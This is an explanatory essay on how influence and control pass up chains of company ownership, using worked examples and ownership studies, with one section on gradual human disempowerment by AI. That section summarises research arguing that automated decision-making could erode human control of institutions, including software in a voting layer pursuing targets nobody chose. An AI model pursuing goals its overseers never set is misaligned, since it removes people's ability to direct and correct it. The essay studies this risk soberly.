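# Tracing human influence through chains of ownership and nested organizations

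## What it means to trace influence to people

Many large companies belong to other organizations rather than to people. A supermarket may belong to a holding company, the holding company to investment funds, and much of the money in those funds to pension schemes with millions of members. Tracing influence through a chain of ownership means working out how far the conduct of the organization at the bottom depends on what the people at the top want. Company lawyers, accountants, economists and sanctions authorities all trace ownership, but for different purposes and by rules that sometimes differ.

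Suppose a nurse has £40,000 in a workplace pension fund worth £20 billion. The fund hires an asset manager, a firm that invests other people's money for a fee, and the manager holds 0.5% of a large company's shares on the fund's behalf. That company, the parent, owns all of a second company, its subsidiary, which runs call centres. The subsidiary's managers decide to close one of them. How much of that decision is the nurse's?

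The nurse owns two millionths of the fund, the fund owns 0.5% of the parent, and the parent owns all of the subsidiary, so her share of the subsidiary is one part in a hundred million. If the subsidiary makes a profit of £100 million, £1 of it is hers. This calculation is fine as an account of the money, but it is much less clear that it measures her part in the closure. She has never heard of the subsidiary, and the call centre would have closed even if she had objected. But it would be odd to conclude that savers have nothing to do with the closure, because their money is the only reason the asset manager has any votes in the parent.

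Each organization or decision-maker between the nurse and the closure is a layer. She herself is a final holder: nobody owns shares in her.

### Shares, boards, subsidiaries and funds

The law treats a company as a person, so a company can own property, sign contracts and owe money in its own name. Its owners hold shares, and an ordinary share usually gives its holder a claim to part of any profit the company pays out and a vote at the shareholders' meeting. Shareholders mainly vote on who sits on the board of directors.

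The board then runs the company, or appoints the executives who do. Shareholders do not run the business, and their rights to oversee it are "attenuated", according to a law casebook on Open Casebook. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, section 141(a) of the State of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts the business of every company under the management or direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's founding document provides otherwise. Some major transactions need the stockholders' consent as well as the board's, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language account of that law, but closing a call centre is unlikely to be one of them. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders. These duties offer some protection, but directors can look after stockholders' interests without doing what they ask.

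A company that controls another is its holding company, or parent, and the company it controls is its subsidiary. Under section 1159 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, a company can qualify as a holding company in three ways. It may have a majority of the voting rights in the other company. It may be a member of the other company (in practice, usually a shareholder) with the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board. Or it may be a member that alone controls a majority of the votes under an agreement with the other members. A subsidiary's own subsidiary also counts, under the Act, as a subsidiary of the company at the top.

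All three tests concern votes and appointments, not profit, so a parent could in principle take very little of a subsidiary's earnings and still be its parent. The subsidiary also remains a separate legal entity, as the law firm EM Law (2024) explains, which can limit the parent's liability for what the subsidiary does. The same body of law therefore traces control up the chain of ownership but often assigns liability for damage only to the company that caused it.

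A fund is a pool of money that investors own together. The fund owns shares in companies, and the asset manager who runs it chooses what to buy and commonly casts the shareholder votes. A pension fund is a fund that exists to pay pensions. Its trustees or board often hire asset managers to invest the money. The nurse's pension depends on what her savings earn. Other schemes promise a pension based on salary. In those schemes, even the link between company profits and the member's income is mostly gone, because the employer has to make up any shortfall.

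Chains like hers are ordinary. *Boards and Shareholders* (Enriques, 2024) sorts the largest shareholders of big European companies by type. The largest shareholder was an asset manager in 38 companies, an individual, family, insider or other company in 15, a government in 8, and a foundation or mutual body in 4. The biggest institutional investor had about 6.5% of a company in the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large companies in the euro area, and about 8.2% of one of the largest British companies. With 6.5% of the votes, an asset manager is far from being a holding company under section 1159. For a company like that, the legal chain of parents and subsidiaries ends at the listed company itself, several layers before it reaches a person.

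### Income rights, control rights and influence

An income right, which people in finance call a cash-flow right, is a claim to part of an organization's profits. A control right is a legal power over its decisions, such as a vote or the power to appoint directors. A single share often carries both rights, so it is easy to treat them as the same.

A person can receive income from a company without having any formal say over it. Some companies issue shares that carry a dividend but no vote. A retired teacher who owns 10% of a company through such shares may receive a large sum every year, but she can't vote on the company's decisions. The nurse's position is similar, except that the votes exist and somebody else casts them.

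Influence is the degree to which what an organization does depends on what a person wants. We can test for it by imagining that the person wanted something different, holding everything else fixed, and asking whether the organization would have acted differently. For example, a founder may have sold all her shares and left the board, but the directors still phone her before any big decision. If they closed a call centre but would have kept it open had she objected, she had influence over the closure, even though she isn't on the shareholder register. A person can also have a control right without having influence. Someone with 2% of the votes in a company where another shareholder has the remaining 98% has a valid control right, but will never change an outcome by using it.

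Rights are therefore evidence of influence, sometimes good evidence, but a right can fail to give its holder influence for mundane reasons. Investors' voting instructions often pass through banks and other intermediaries before reaching the companies whose shares they hold. ECGI, the European Corporate Governance Institute, describes long chains of these intermediaries as a "black box" and notes that investors frequently get no confirmation that their votes arrived and were counted. Participants at a London roundtable, in the report by ECGI (2026), saw the problem as operational rather than legal. Investors in this position still have the right to vote but cannot tell whether using it had any effect.

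Control is a more demanding standard than influence. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A person in control needs a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening, and the goals of any subordinate bodies must align well enough with her own. The nurse has no such loop for the call centre. The founder on the telephone has influence, but whether she has control depends on how reliably the directors follow her advice.

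The condition about foregone conclusions also matters for tracing. The nurse wants the parent company to make money, and it tries to, but it would try just as hard if she wanted the opposite. Because the company's conduct does not depend on her wishes, the agreement between them is no evidence that she influences it. An organization can serve people well for years without being responsive to them, and this shows only when what it does starts to diverge from what they want.

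Influence also belongs to groups, not only to individuals. If every member of the fund had a pot the size of the nurse's, the fund would have half a million members. One member changing her mind has no effect, but if they all changed their minds together, they might well move the trustees, then the asset manager, then the parent's board. Chin and colleagues similarly treat control as relative to who is supposed to have it and at what level. A measure that examines members one at a time could find no influence and miss what the half million have together.

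### Why this has become a question about AI

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their own institutions without any sudden event. Most scenarios of AI catastrophe do involve a fairly sudden event, in which AI systems outmanoeuvre the people meant to control them. The paper's later conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, keeps the central claim that incremental improvements in AI pose a substantial risk of eventual human disempowerment, even if AI systems make no coordinated attempt to take power.

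The argument starts from the view that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because they need people as workers, managers, officials and customers, and people who are needed can push back. If machines become more competitive than people in almost all of these roles, including decision-making, organizations that replace people will do better than those that don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots affect the people who use them, says that humans then become less central to the economy and to culture, and so less able to keep those systems in line with human values. Nobody has to intend this result. Each decision to hand something over can be reasonable, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out, but the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge and revise decisions.

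The end state in that last paper is a world where people remain numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence over where civilization is going. In ownership terms, they could keep their income rights, and might formally keep their control rights too, but still lose that influence.

Ownership also provides an obvious reply to the argument. If machines ran the companies, the shareholders would still own them, receive the profits, and be able to spend the money on whatever they like. Companies today mostly do return their surplus to their owners, even though the owners have little idea what goes on inside them. On this view, the danger is that power becomes concentrated among those who own a lot, which would be bad for everyone else but would still leave some humans in charge. The reply is serious, but it assumes that a share carries control as well as income.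 An income right that survives automation guarantees the holder money for as long as others honour it, but it need not let her change what the company does. The nurse's case shows that she can lack this control even with human managers in every layer.

Her case also counts against the alarm. If savers had almost no influence over call centres before automation, automation cannot take much from them. Chin and colleagues say that the potential for losing control has existed for a long time and does not require anything close to superintelligence. Showing that influence has eroded requires measuring it before and after. Kulveit and his co-authors have offered a mechanism and a forecast, which are reasons to take those measurements but do not establish that erosion has occurred.

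Attempts to quantify human influence soon raise the question of ownership. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores human agency from 0, for none, to 1, for strong and effective influence. It acknowledges that the score does not show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest, and that the assessment involves value judgements about which forms of influence matter. Other proposals try to measure how much of the decision-making humans still do.

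Anyone measuring how much human influence is left first has to say what makes an organization's influence human, and which humans it runs through. Suppose two call-centre companies have the same shareholders. In one, managers decide which sites to close. In the other, software decides and a director signs whatever it produces. The two companies score the same if an organization's influence counts as human because humans own it, but the second scores close to zero if it counts as human because humans make its decisions. An economy could therefore move entirely from the first kind of company to the second with no change in the ownership measure, even as the decision measure fell close to zero.

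### What a measure has to settle

Putting a number on the nurse's influence requires a rule for combining the stakes along her chain. The product rule multiplies them, which gives her one part in a hundred million. The weakest-link rule credits the holder at the top with the smallest stake in the chain. The threshold rule treats any stake above a set level, often 50%, as full control and any stake below it as none. These rules can give very different results for the same chain, and a rule that works for tracing money may not work for tracing decisions.

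Another problem is double counting, which happens when every owner in the chain gets credit. The parent gets full credit for the closure because it owns the subsidiary outright. The asset manager then gets credit for its part of the parent, the pension fund for the holding it has through the manager, and the nurse for her small share of the fund. These credits add up to more than one closure. The problem is worse if her pension fund also reaches the parent by a second route, such as shares in a bank that has its own stake, or if two companies in the chain own shares in each other, so that following the ownership upwards leads back to where it began.

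Ownership shares also don't measure how much of the owners' intent is lost as it passes down the chain. The trustees may want steady employment in the region, the asset manager may take this as a request for steady returns, and the subsidiary may end up with a cost target. A layer's retention rate is the share of its decisions that come out as the layer above intended, and shareholder registers don't record it. Even with a rate for every layer, one would still need to know how the losses combine, since a later layer can correct an earlier one's mistake or make it worse.

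Automation can raise or lower the retention rate, and ownership records don't show which, or by how much. Suppose software takes over the asset manager's voting, making that an automated layer. The software might follow the trustees' instructions more faithfully than the staff it replaced, which would give the nurse's fund more influence. Or it might pursue a target that no one above it chose. Part of what the parent company does would then trace back to no person, leaving an unattributed remainder, even though the nurse's £1 would still arrive as usual.

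## Subsidiaries and holding companies

Suppose a founder owns 60% of a holding company, H. H owns 55% of a second company, S, and S owns 51% of a third, T. Every share carries one vote and an equal claim on profit, and nothing else links the founder to T. How much of T should we credit to her?

The product rule gives 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.51, or 16.8%. The weakest-link rule gives 51%, the smallest of the three stakes. The threshold rule, set at 50%, gives 100% because every stake in the chain is a majority.

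All three sums are correct, but they measure different things.

### Following a dividend up the chain

The product rule is correct for income. Suppose T pays £100 million in dividends, the payments a company makes to shareholders from its profits. S receives £51 million and T's other shareholders receive £49 million. S then pays all of this out, with 55% (£28.05 million) going to H and £22.95 million to the outside shareholders in S. When H does the same, the founder receives 60% (£16.83 million) and the outside shareholders in H receive £11.22 million.

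The founder's £16.83 million and the three sums that went to outsiders add up to £100 million, so each pound has gone to exactly one person. The other rules fail this test. If she could claim 51% of T's profit, and T's outside shareholders kept their 49%, nothing would be left for the outsiders in H and S, who paid for their shares and certainly own something.

Almeida, Park and colleagues (2010) use the same reasoning in *The structure and formation of business groups*, following one dollar of dividends through a group of companies. They add that the method works even if no company pays a dividend, because 16.8% of any money T keeps is still the founder's. Simple multiplication fails when companies in the chain own shares in each other. When a company issues shares with different dividends, the figure to multiply at that link is the fraction of the dividends, not the fraction of the votes.

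The founder's 16.8% share of T's profit is a poor guide to who decides what T does. Suppose she wants a new board at T. She can choose H's board, H's board decides how H votes its 55% of S, and S's board decides how S votes its 51% of T. If the directors at each level do as she asks, she will get the new board even if everyone entitled to the other 83.2% of T's profit opposes her.

Under the threshold rule, 100% means that she wins any contested vote, even if she doesn't have all the votes.

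The 51% is harder to interpret. It is best understood as the highest voting threshold for control that every link in the chain would meet. If control required 52% of the votes, the chain would break at T. The figure is not a count of her own votes in T, because she has none and S casts them. It is also not her chance of winning, which is 100% if the directors cooperate.

The three numbers also change by different amounts after a small sale. If S sold 2% of T's shares and kept 49%, the product would fall from 16.8% to 16.2%, the weakest link from 51% to 49%, and the threshold figure from 100% to 0%. The founder's income would barely change, but she would lose a guaranteed majority.

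Under the threshold rule, the 50% test has to come first, at each link. Anyone who multiplies the stakes first will get 16.8% for the founder and wrongly conclude that the founder has no control of T. *Controlling firms through the Majority Voting Rule* (Chapelle and Szafarz, 2005) shows that multiplying first can also indicate control where there is none. A shareholder might own 40% of a company directly, and also own 40% of an intermediate firm that holds 51% of the same company. Her income share is 40% plus 20.4%, or 60.4%. But if someone else owns the other 60% of the intermediate firm, that person decides how it votes its 51% and can always outvote her.

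Another of Chapelle and Szafarz's examples, adapted here to use people, shows how much income and control can differ. Ana owns 40% of a company. A holding firm owns 50%, and that firm belongs 60% to Ben and 40% to Cleo. Ana's income share is 40%, Ben's is 30% and Cleo's is 20%. Chapelle and Szafarz give Ben all of the control and Ana none, although she has the largest claim on the profits. They treat exactly half the votes as enough for control, which is a little awkward because two holders with half each would both qualify. Their version of the rule is milder than the all-or-nothing one, because if nobody has a majority, each holder keeps her own percentage.

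### How a pyramid works

The founder's chain is a pyramid, in which she controls the bottom company with only a small share of its profits. That share shrinks with each company she adds. If each of the *n* stakes in the chain is 51%, her share of the bottom company's profits is 0.51 to the power *n*, but she still controls it because every stake is a majority.

| Steps in the chain | Share of income | Weakest link | Threshold rule (50%) |
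|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 100% |
| 2 | 26.0% | 51% | 100% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 51% | 100% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 51% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 51% | 100% |

Suppose the company at the bottom of a chain is worth £1 billion and the companies above it own nothing else and have no debts. Buying 51% of it directly would cost £510 million. A holder with 51% at each step needs only £133 million of her own money through a chain of three steps, and about £35 million through five. Outside investors supply the rest, but they don't have enough votes at any level to choose the board.

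The gap matters because it changes what the person in control stands to gain. *How Weak Is the Weakest-Link Principle?* (Edwards and Weichenrieder, 2004) describes how a controlling shareholder can use transactions between companies to move profit from one she partly owns to one she owns outright. In the earlier example of the founder with 60%, 55% and 51%, T might overpay by £10 million for services from a firm that is entirely hers. The firm would gain £10 million and her share of T's loss would be £1.7 million, leaving her £8.3 million better off at the expense of the outside shareholders in T, S and H. If she owned all of T, the same payment would gain her nothing. A larger share of T's income, unlike a larger share of the votes, therefore gives her a reason to leave the money there.

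### Who stands behind large companies

For much of the twentieth century, economists pictured the large company as Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had described it in 1932, with shares scattered among many small holders and managers who answered to no particular owner. Tracing the ownership of such a company upwards would not lead to anyone who controlled it.

*Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1998) traces who controls the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 wealthy economies, 540 in all, and a sample of medium-sized ones, mostly using data from 1995 and 1996. Where a large shareholder is itself a company, the paper looks up that company's large shareholders, and so on until it reaches a family, a state or an organization with no large shareholder of its own. It counts a company as having a controlling owner if a chain of stakes above 20%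 leads to such a shareholder, then repeats the analysis with a 10% threshold.

At the 20% level, 36% of the large companies were widely held, meaning they had no controlling owner. Families controlled 30% and states controlled 18%. At the 10% level, only 24% were widely held. Among the medium-sized companies, 24% were widely held at the 20% level and 11% at the 10% level, and families were the most common owners at both. The old picture of widely held companies fit some countries, but it was far from a general description of big business. At the 20% level, all 20 of the large British companies were widely held, as were 18 of the 20 Japanese ones and 16 of the 20 American ones.

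Pyramids included 26% of the large companies with a controlling owner. This count is conservative because La Porta and colleagues called a structure a pyramid only if it had a listed company in the middle. The founder's chain would not qualify if H and S were private.

La Porta and colleagues required every link to clear the cut-off, but they took the owner's stake to be the one in the last link. Later researchers usually attribute the weakest-link rule to this study, which isn't quite right, as Almeida and colleagues point out in a footnote. The two rules give different figures for one of the study's own cases, Hutchison Whampoa, then the third most valuable company in Hong Kong. The family of Li Ka-shing owned 35% of a company called Cheung Kong, which controlled 43.9% of Hutchison Whampoa. The family's stake is 43.9% by the last link and 35% by the weakest link, while its share of the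 income is the product, 15.4%. The distinction hardly matters for the headline counts, because a single chain clears 20% at every link exactly when its weakest link does. It matters when someone uses the percentage itself to measure how much control the family has.

*The separation of ownership and control in East Asian Corporations* (Claessens, Djankov and Lang, 2000) extended the work to 2,980 companies in nine economies, and did use the weakest-link rule. More than two-thirds of the companies had a single controlling shareholder. Shareholders often held a larger share of control than of income, through pyramids and through companies that owned shares in each other, and the gap was widest in family-controlled and small companies. Managers of companies with concentrated ownership tended to be relatives of the controlling shareholder. The sample was incomplete because the researchers found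 ownership data for only a little over half of the 5,284 listed companies in the nine economies.

Two years later, *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings* (Claessens, Djankov and colleagues, 2002) tested whether the gap between control and income was bad for other shareholders. It covered 1,301 companies in eight of the economies, leaving out Japan. For example, if a family owns 11% of one company, which owns 21% of another, the weakest-link rule gives the family 11% of the control of the second company, and the product rule gives it about 2% of the income. Across the sample, companies had a higher market value relative to their assets when the largest shareholder had a larger share of the income, and a lower one when that shareholder's share of the control exceeded their share of the income. One would expect this if investors feared the sort of transaction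 that made the founder £8.3 million.

Companies in pyramids may earn less because they were already less profitable when families put them there. Almeida and colleagues found this tendency in the Korean business groups they studied. A company's profits before it joined the group predicted where the controlling family would place it, and its profits did not fall afterwards. Market values in the same data were still lower where the gap between control and income was wider, at least on one measure of control. But since the poor earnings may have come first, it is harder to treat the whole difference as money that controlling families have taken.

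All of these results depend on what share of the votes the researcher counts as control. For example, Peter Munk, the founder, chairman and chief executive of the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold, controlled a holding company that had 16.3% of Barrick's votes. Barrick therefore counts as widely held at a 20% cut-off and as family-controlled at 10%.

Chapelle and Szafarz object to any cut-off below 50%, because a holder with less than half the votes can always lose control to a takeover or to an alliance of the other holders. With a 20% cut-off, a company can have as many as four controllers at once. They also ask why, if 20% were enough, so many investors would tie up their money in stakes of more than half. In Austria, Belgium, Germany and Italy, the largest voting block in the typical listed company was above 50%.

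This argument is good on security but weaker on who runs the company in the meantime. If the other 80% of the shares belong to thousands of people who rarely vote, a holder with 20% may get her way for decades. Chapelle and Szafarz themselves note that the typical largest block in Britain and America was under 10%, so hardly any shareholder there would count as a controller under a 50% rule. The low cut-offs are guesses about how the other shareholders behave, and may well be more accurate in London or New York than in a company where somebody else has 55%.

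### Two holders with the same score

The best-known objection to the weakest-link rule compares two short chains. In each, a holder owns part of a company that owns 25% of another, but the holder's stake is 26% in the first chain and 90% in the second. Edwards and Weichenrieder point out that the rule gives both holders 25%, the smallest stake in each chain. Yet the holder with 90% can dictate how the intermediate company votes, while the holder with 26% may have to persuade other shareholders or could be outvoted.

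| Stakes in the chain | Product | Weakest link | Threshold rule (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 55%, 51% | 16.8% | 51% | 100% |
| 26%, 25% | 6.5% | 25% | 0% |
| 90%, 25% | 22.5% | 25% | 0% |

The threshold rule doesn't separate the two holders either, because 25% is not a majority and both get zero. Only the product rule puts the 90% holder ahead. But it also puts her ahead of the founder in the top row, who has a majority at every step and can't be outvoted anywhere, so the product isn't a better measure of control. It happens to rank the two holders correctly because a bigger stake brings more income as well as more security.

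The SK group in Korea shows how much the upper link can matter. At the end of 2003, its central company, SK Corporation, had a market value of about $2.9 billion. It owned 20% of SK Telecom, worth $13.6 billion, and 39% of SK Networks, worth $4.3 billion. Almeida and colleagues recount that during that year an activist investor, the Sovereign Fund, built up a 15% stake in SK Corporation and began to threaten a takeover. At the December price, that stake was worth around $435 million. For that sum, the fund could challenge the group's leaders for control of a company that held large voting blocks in two more valuable ones. If the leaders had owned 90% of SK Corporation, no outsider could have bought enough shares to threaten a takeover.

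A second difficulty appears when a company has more than one large shareholder. Edwards and Weichenrieder illustrate it with the German company Linotype-Hell in 1991, when Siemens had 33.33% of the votes, a firm called Frega had 16.67%, and the rest were dispersed. The Siemens family had 10% of the votes in Siemens. Commerzbank, a large German bank, had 40% of Frega, and three other owners had 20% each.

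The usual way to find a company's ultimate owner is to start with its largest direct shareholder and trace ownership upwards. For Linotype-Hell, this leads through Siemens to the Siemens family, and the smallest stake in that chain, its weakest link, is 10%. The family therefore counts as the ultimate owner, even though Commerzbank's chain through Frega has a higher weakest link of 16.67%. Raising the cut-off to 20% excludes the family's stake, so the search stops at Siemens, a widely held company, which then counts as the ultimate owner.

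Edwards and Weichenrieder think it is hard to tell whether the family or the bank had more say, and that seems right, because the bank faced three sizeable co-owners in Frega while the family faced only scattered shareholders in Siemens. They object that the rule doesn't help answer the question because it doesn't account for how large shareholders interact. They also cite figures showing that companies with more than one large shareholder are not rare. Among European companies with a controlling owner above 20%, 45.3% had a second ultimate owner with at least 10% of the votes. In Asia, 32.2% did.

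Many researchers used the weakest-link rule mostly because they could get the data for it. The rule needs only one number for each link, and researchers don't have to know who owns the remaining shares or how those people vote. Most of the countries in the study by La Porta and colleagues required companies to disclose stakes of 10% or less, so the necessary figures often existed. A measure that takes the other shareholders into account also needs data on them, and usually an assumption about the ones too small to appear in the records, which makes it hard to use in a survey of thousands of companies.

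The rule also avoids the worst error of multiplying the shareholdings, which is that the product shrinks towards zero in a long chain of majorities even though the person at the top can still choose every board. In a simple pyramid, it satisfies the sensible principle that nobody has a firmer hold on a company at the bottom than on the companies through which she controls it.

Even basic ownership data can be missing. At the end of 1996, only 14 of the Samsung group's 55 companies were listed. Claessens and colleagues had data only for listed companies, and they warn that this can lead to large underestimates. Samsung Life Insurance, which was unlisted, owned part of Samsung Corporation, and the same family controlled both. Leaving out the insurer's stake made the family's control of Samsung Corporation look smaller than it was, an error that no rule for combining stakes can correct.

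The weakest-link rule is a reasonable way to sort large numbers of companies into those that someone controls and those that no one controls. It is much less reliable as a measure of how much control that person has, and Edwards et al. (2009) later found that it performed poorly against rival measures on German data.

### The critical control threshold

Business groups are often more complicated than a single chain. A family may own shares in a company both directly and through two subsidiaries. One way to extend the weakest-link rule is to take the smallest stake in each chain and add the results, but the sum has no obvious meaning and can exceed 100%. If companies own shares in each other in a loop, the number of chains is infinite and the rule gives no answer.

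Almeida and colleagues replace it with a measure they call the critical control threshold. They assume that a family controls a company if and only if it commands at least a certain percentage of the votes, and that a family that controls a company also commands all the votes that company has in others. For any given percentage, these assumptions determine which companies the family controls. A company's critical control threshold is the highest percentage at which the family still controls it.

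The founder whose chain has links of 60%, 55% and 51% controls H, S and T if control takes 50% of the votes. If it takes more than 51%, she loses T. T's critical control threshold is therefore 51%, the same as its weakest link, as it is in any simple chain.

The two measures differ when she has a second route to T. Suppose she also buys 10% of T directly. She now commands 61% of T's votes, 51% through S and 10% in her own name, and adding up the smallest stakes also gives 61%. But she commands S's votes only if she controls S, where she has 55% through H. If control required 56%, she would lose S and its 51% of T, leaving only her own 10%. T's critical control threshold is therefore 55%. The extra shares raise it from 51%, but it can't reach 61% because most of those votes depend on her control of S. Her share of T's income rises by 10 percentage points, to 26.8%.

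The Korean groups, known as chaebols, were a good place to try this because the largest have had to report their complete ownership, including stakes in private companies, to Korea's Fair Trade Commission since the 1990s. Almeida and colleagues obtained the records for 1998 to 2004, which covered 47 family-controlled groups and 1,085 companies. Most of the chains were short, typically with one company between the family and the company at the end. But a quarter of the yearly records were for companies in ownership loops, where the weakest-link rule would not have worked.

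In the median company, the family was entitled to 13% of the income. The family and the companies it controlled had 68% of the votes. The critical control threshold was 30%.

The last two figures both describe control. The 68% is the share of votes that the family and its companies cast at the final shareholders' meeting, while the 30% also reflects how firmly the family holds those companies. A family with a score of 30% keeps control if 30% of the votes is enough to control a company in Korea, but loses it if the real requirement is 40%, however many votes it and its companies cast at the final meeting. Korean regulators use the method that produces the 68%. That figure is probably better for predicting who would win a vote tomorrow, but the 30% is more informative about how easily the family could lose its position.

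This method is clearly better than the weakest-link rule for complicated groups, and its assumptions are explicit, so people can dispute them. The objection about the two holders still applies, because the method gives the same results as the weakest-link rule in simple chains. The holder with 26% and 25% and the holder with 90% and 25% are both assigned 25%. The method also still assumes that a certain percentage of votes brings control, whoever owns the rest.

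### Control that does not come from owning more

So far every share has carried one vote. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis list three main ways for someone to control a company with a small part of its equity: pyramids, companies that own each other's shares, and dual-class stock. A company with dual-class stock issues one kind of share with many votes and another with few or none. The founders keep the first kind and sell the second. The shares that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, first sold to the public had no votes (Solomon, 2019, *Importance of Inferior Voting Rights*).

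Dual-class stock can separate control from income in one step, while a pyramid takes several. Munk had 79.7% of the votes in the holding company that owned 16.3% of Barrick Gold, but only 7.3% of its capital. Multiplying the capital stakes gives him 1.2% of Barrick's income, while the weakest link in the chain of votes is 16.3%. For companies like this, one has to use capital stakes to trace income and voting stakes to trace control, without mixing the two.

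In the large companies that La Porta and colleagues studied, unequal votes made little difference on average. A shareholder needed 18.6% of the capital to get 20% of the votes, although 4.5% was enough in ABB, a Swedish engineering company. In the United States, dual-class stock matters more than pyramids do. *Benefits and Costs of Control-Enhancing Mechanisms in U.S. Family Firms* reports that founding families often own their shares through trusts, foundations and other companies, but that this rarely separates their votes from their income. Dual-class shares and voting agreements between shareholders cause most of that separation. Families also add to their control in ways that a register of shareholders doesn't show, by taking more board seats than their votes would justify or by having a relative serve as chief executive.

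A right to appoint directors can extend influence even further, as it does at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a business under it to raise money. In October 2025 it reorganized the business as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the other 47%. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

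Someone who saw only that list would misjudge who controls the company. The product rule gives the foundation 26%, which fairly describes its economic stake at the time. No owner meets a 50% threshold for control, but two meet a 20% threshold, and the usual practice of choosing the largest would make Microsoft the controller.

The OpenAI Foundation holds barely a quarter of OpenAI Group's equity, but it has the right to appoint all of the company's directors and can remove them at any time. A safety committee of the foundation can also stop the release of a model, under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. If OpenAI Group were a British company, the foundation would be its holding company under the Companies Act, because it owns shares and has the right to appoint a majority of the board. Issuing new shares to other investors reduces the foundation's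 percentage of the equity but not its right to appoint the board.

It is unclear whether the right gives the foundation influence. When the new structure began, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, so in dismissing the company's directors they would mostly have been dismissing themselves. In November 2023, under the earlier structure, the nonprofit's board removed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted him out were gone. The board had full legal authority, but the company depended on its employees and its main investor, neither of which appeared in the chain of control.

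The foundation also has no shareholders. Its directors choose their own successors, and its share of the profits is for charitable purposes. One chain runs up from OpenAI Group through Microsoft to funds and eventually to savers. Another runs through the foundation, which can choose OpenAI Group's board, to a small group of directors who own none of the foundation's stake.

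## Voting power when voters sit inside other voting bodies

The weakest-link rule uses the size of each stake in a chain and ignores who owns the other shares. But a holder's power depends heavily on the other shareholders. Suppose Maya has 45% of a company's votes, Tom has 35% and Lena has 20%, and a motion needs more than half to pass. None of them can pass a motion alone, but any two of them can, so all three have equal power even though Maya has more than twice as many votes as Lena.

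A small block of votes can also be worthless. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives an example in which four voters have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, and 15 of the 29 are needed to win. Any two of the three larger voters have at least 15 votes together. The smallest voter and any one of the others have at most 14, so the 2 votes never change the result.

Voting power is how often a voter's choice decides the outcome. Measuring it requires specifying which situations to count, and the two best-known indices use different ones.

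### The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published the Shapley-Shubik index in 1954. It is based on voters lining up behind a motion one at a time, in random order. The voter who brings the total above the winning threshold is pivotal, and a voter's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which she is pivotal. Maya, Tom and Lena can line up in six orders. The second to join always completes the majority, and each is second in two of the orders, so each has an index of 1/3.

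The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, ignores the order. It is the share of all possible combinations of the other voters' yes and no votes in which one voter's choice would change the result. With *n* voters, the others can vote in 2 to the power *n* − 1 ways. For Maya, there are four combinations: Tom and Lena both vote yes, both vote no, or split in one of two ways. Her vote changes the result only when they split, so her index is 2/4, or 1/2. Tom and Lena also have 1/2 each. Researchers often rescale the figures to add up to 1, which gives each voter 1/3, the same as Shapley-Shubik.

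Before rescaling, the figure is the chance that Maya decides the vote if everyone else tosses a coin. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a voter's power as the probability that the motion passes if she votes yes, minus the probability that it passes if she votes no. This is very close to influence, except that it covers only the outcome of a vote.

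The two indices can give very different results when one large holder votes alongside many tiny ones, as in many listed companies. Suppose the large holder has a share *x* of the votes, with *x* below one half, and a very large number of small holders have the rest.

In a random line-up, the large holder, with a share *x* of the votes, is equally likely to arrive at any point, so the share of votes ahead of it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 − *x*. The large holder is pivotal if that share is between ½ − *x* and ½, a range of width *x*, so its Shapley-Shubik index is *x*/(1 − *x*). A holder with 40% of the votes has an index of 67%, and one with 5% has an index of 5.3%.

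The Banzhaf index assumes that each small holder votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no. Because there are so many small holders, their votes split almost exactly in half, so the large holder's vote always decides the outcome. Its index is 100%, even if it has only 5% of the votes.

The indices disagree because they assume different things about how similarly the small holders vote. The Shapley-Shubik figure follows from assuming that all voters share a common leaning, which could be anywhere from certain opposition to certain support. If 60% of the small holders oppose a motion, a holder with 5% can't rescue it. If countless small holders instead vote by independent coin toss, they never lean that far, so the 5% holder always decides. Which assumption is better depends on how shareholders actually vote, which may differ between companies.

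The Banzhaf figure is also sensitive to how the small holdings are divided. Edwards and Weichenrieder compare countless tiny holders with 190 holders who have 0.5% each. The Shapley-Shubik index of the holder with 5% barely changes, from 5.26% to 5.24%, but the rescaled Banzhaf index drops from 100% to 5.91%. Most of this drop comes from the rescaling. If the 190 holders toss coins, the large holder still decides about 53% of votes. But each small holder now has a 4% to 5% chance of being decisive, and the sum of those chances far exceeds the large holder's chance. A rescaled index is a share of a total, so one shouldn't read it as a chance of getting one's way.

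Shareholder records usually leave out the smallest holders, so Edwards and Weichenrieder (2009) preferred the index that depends less on guesses about them. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors, uses only the Banzhaf index. It cites work by Dennis Leech showing that the Shapley-Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's actual influence when there are a few large holders and many small ones.

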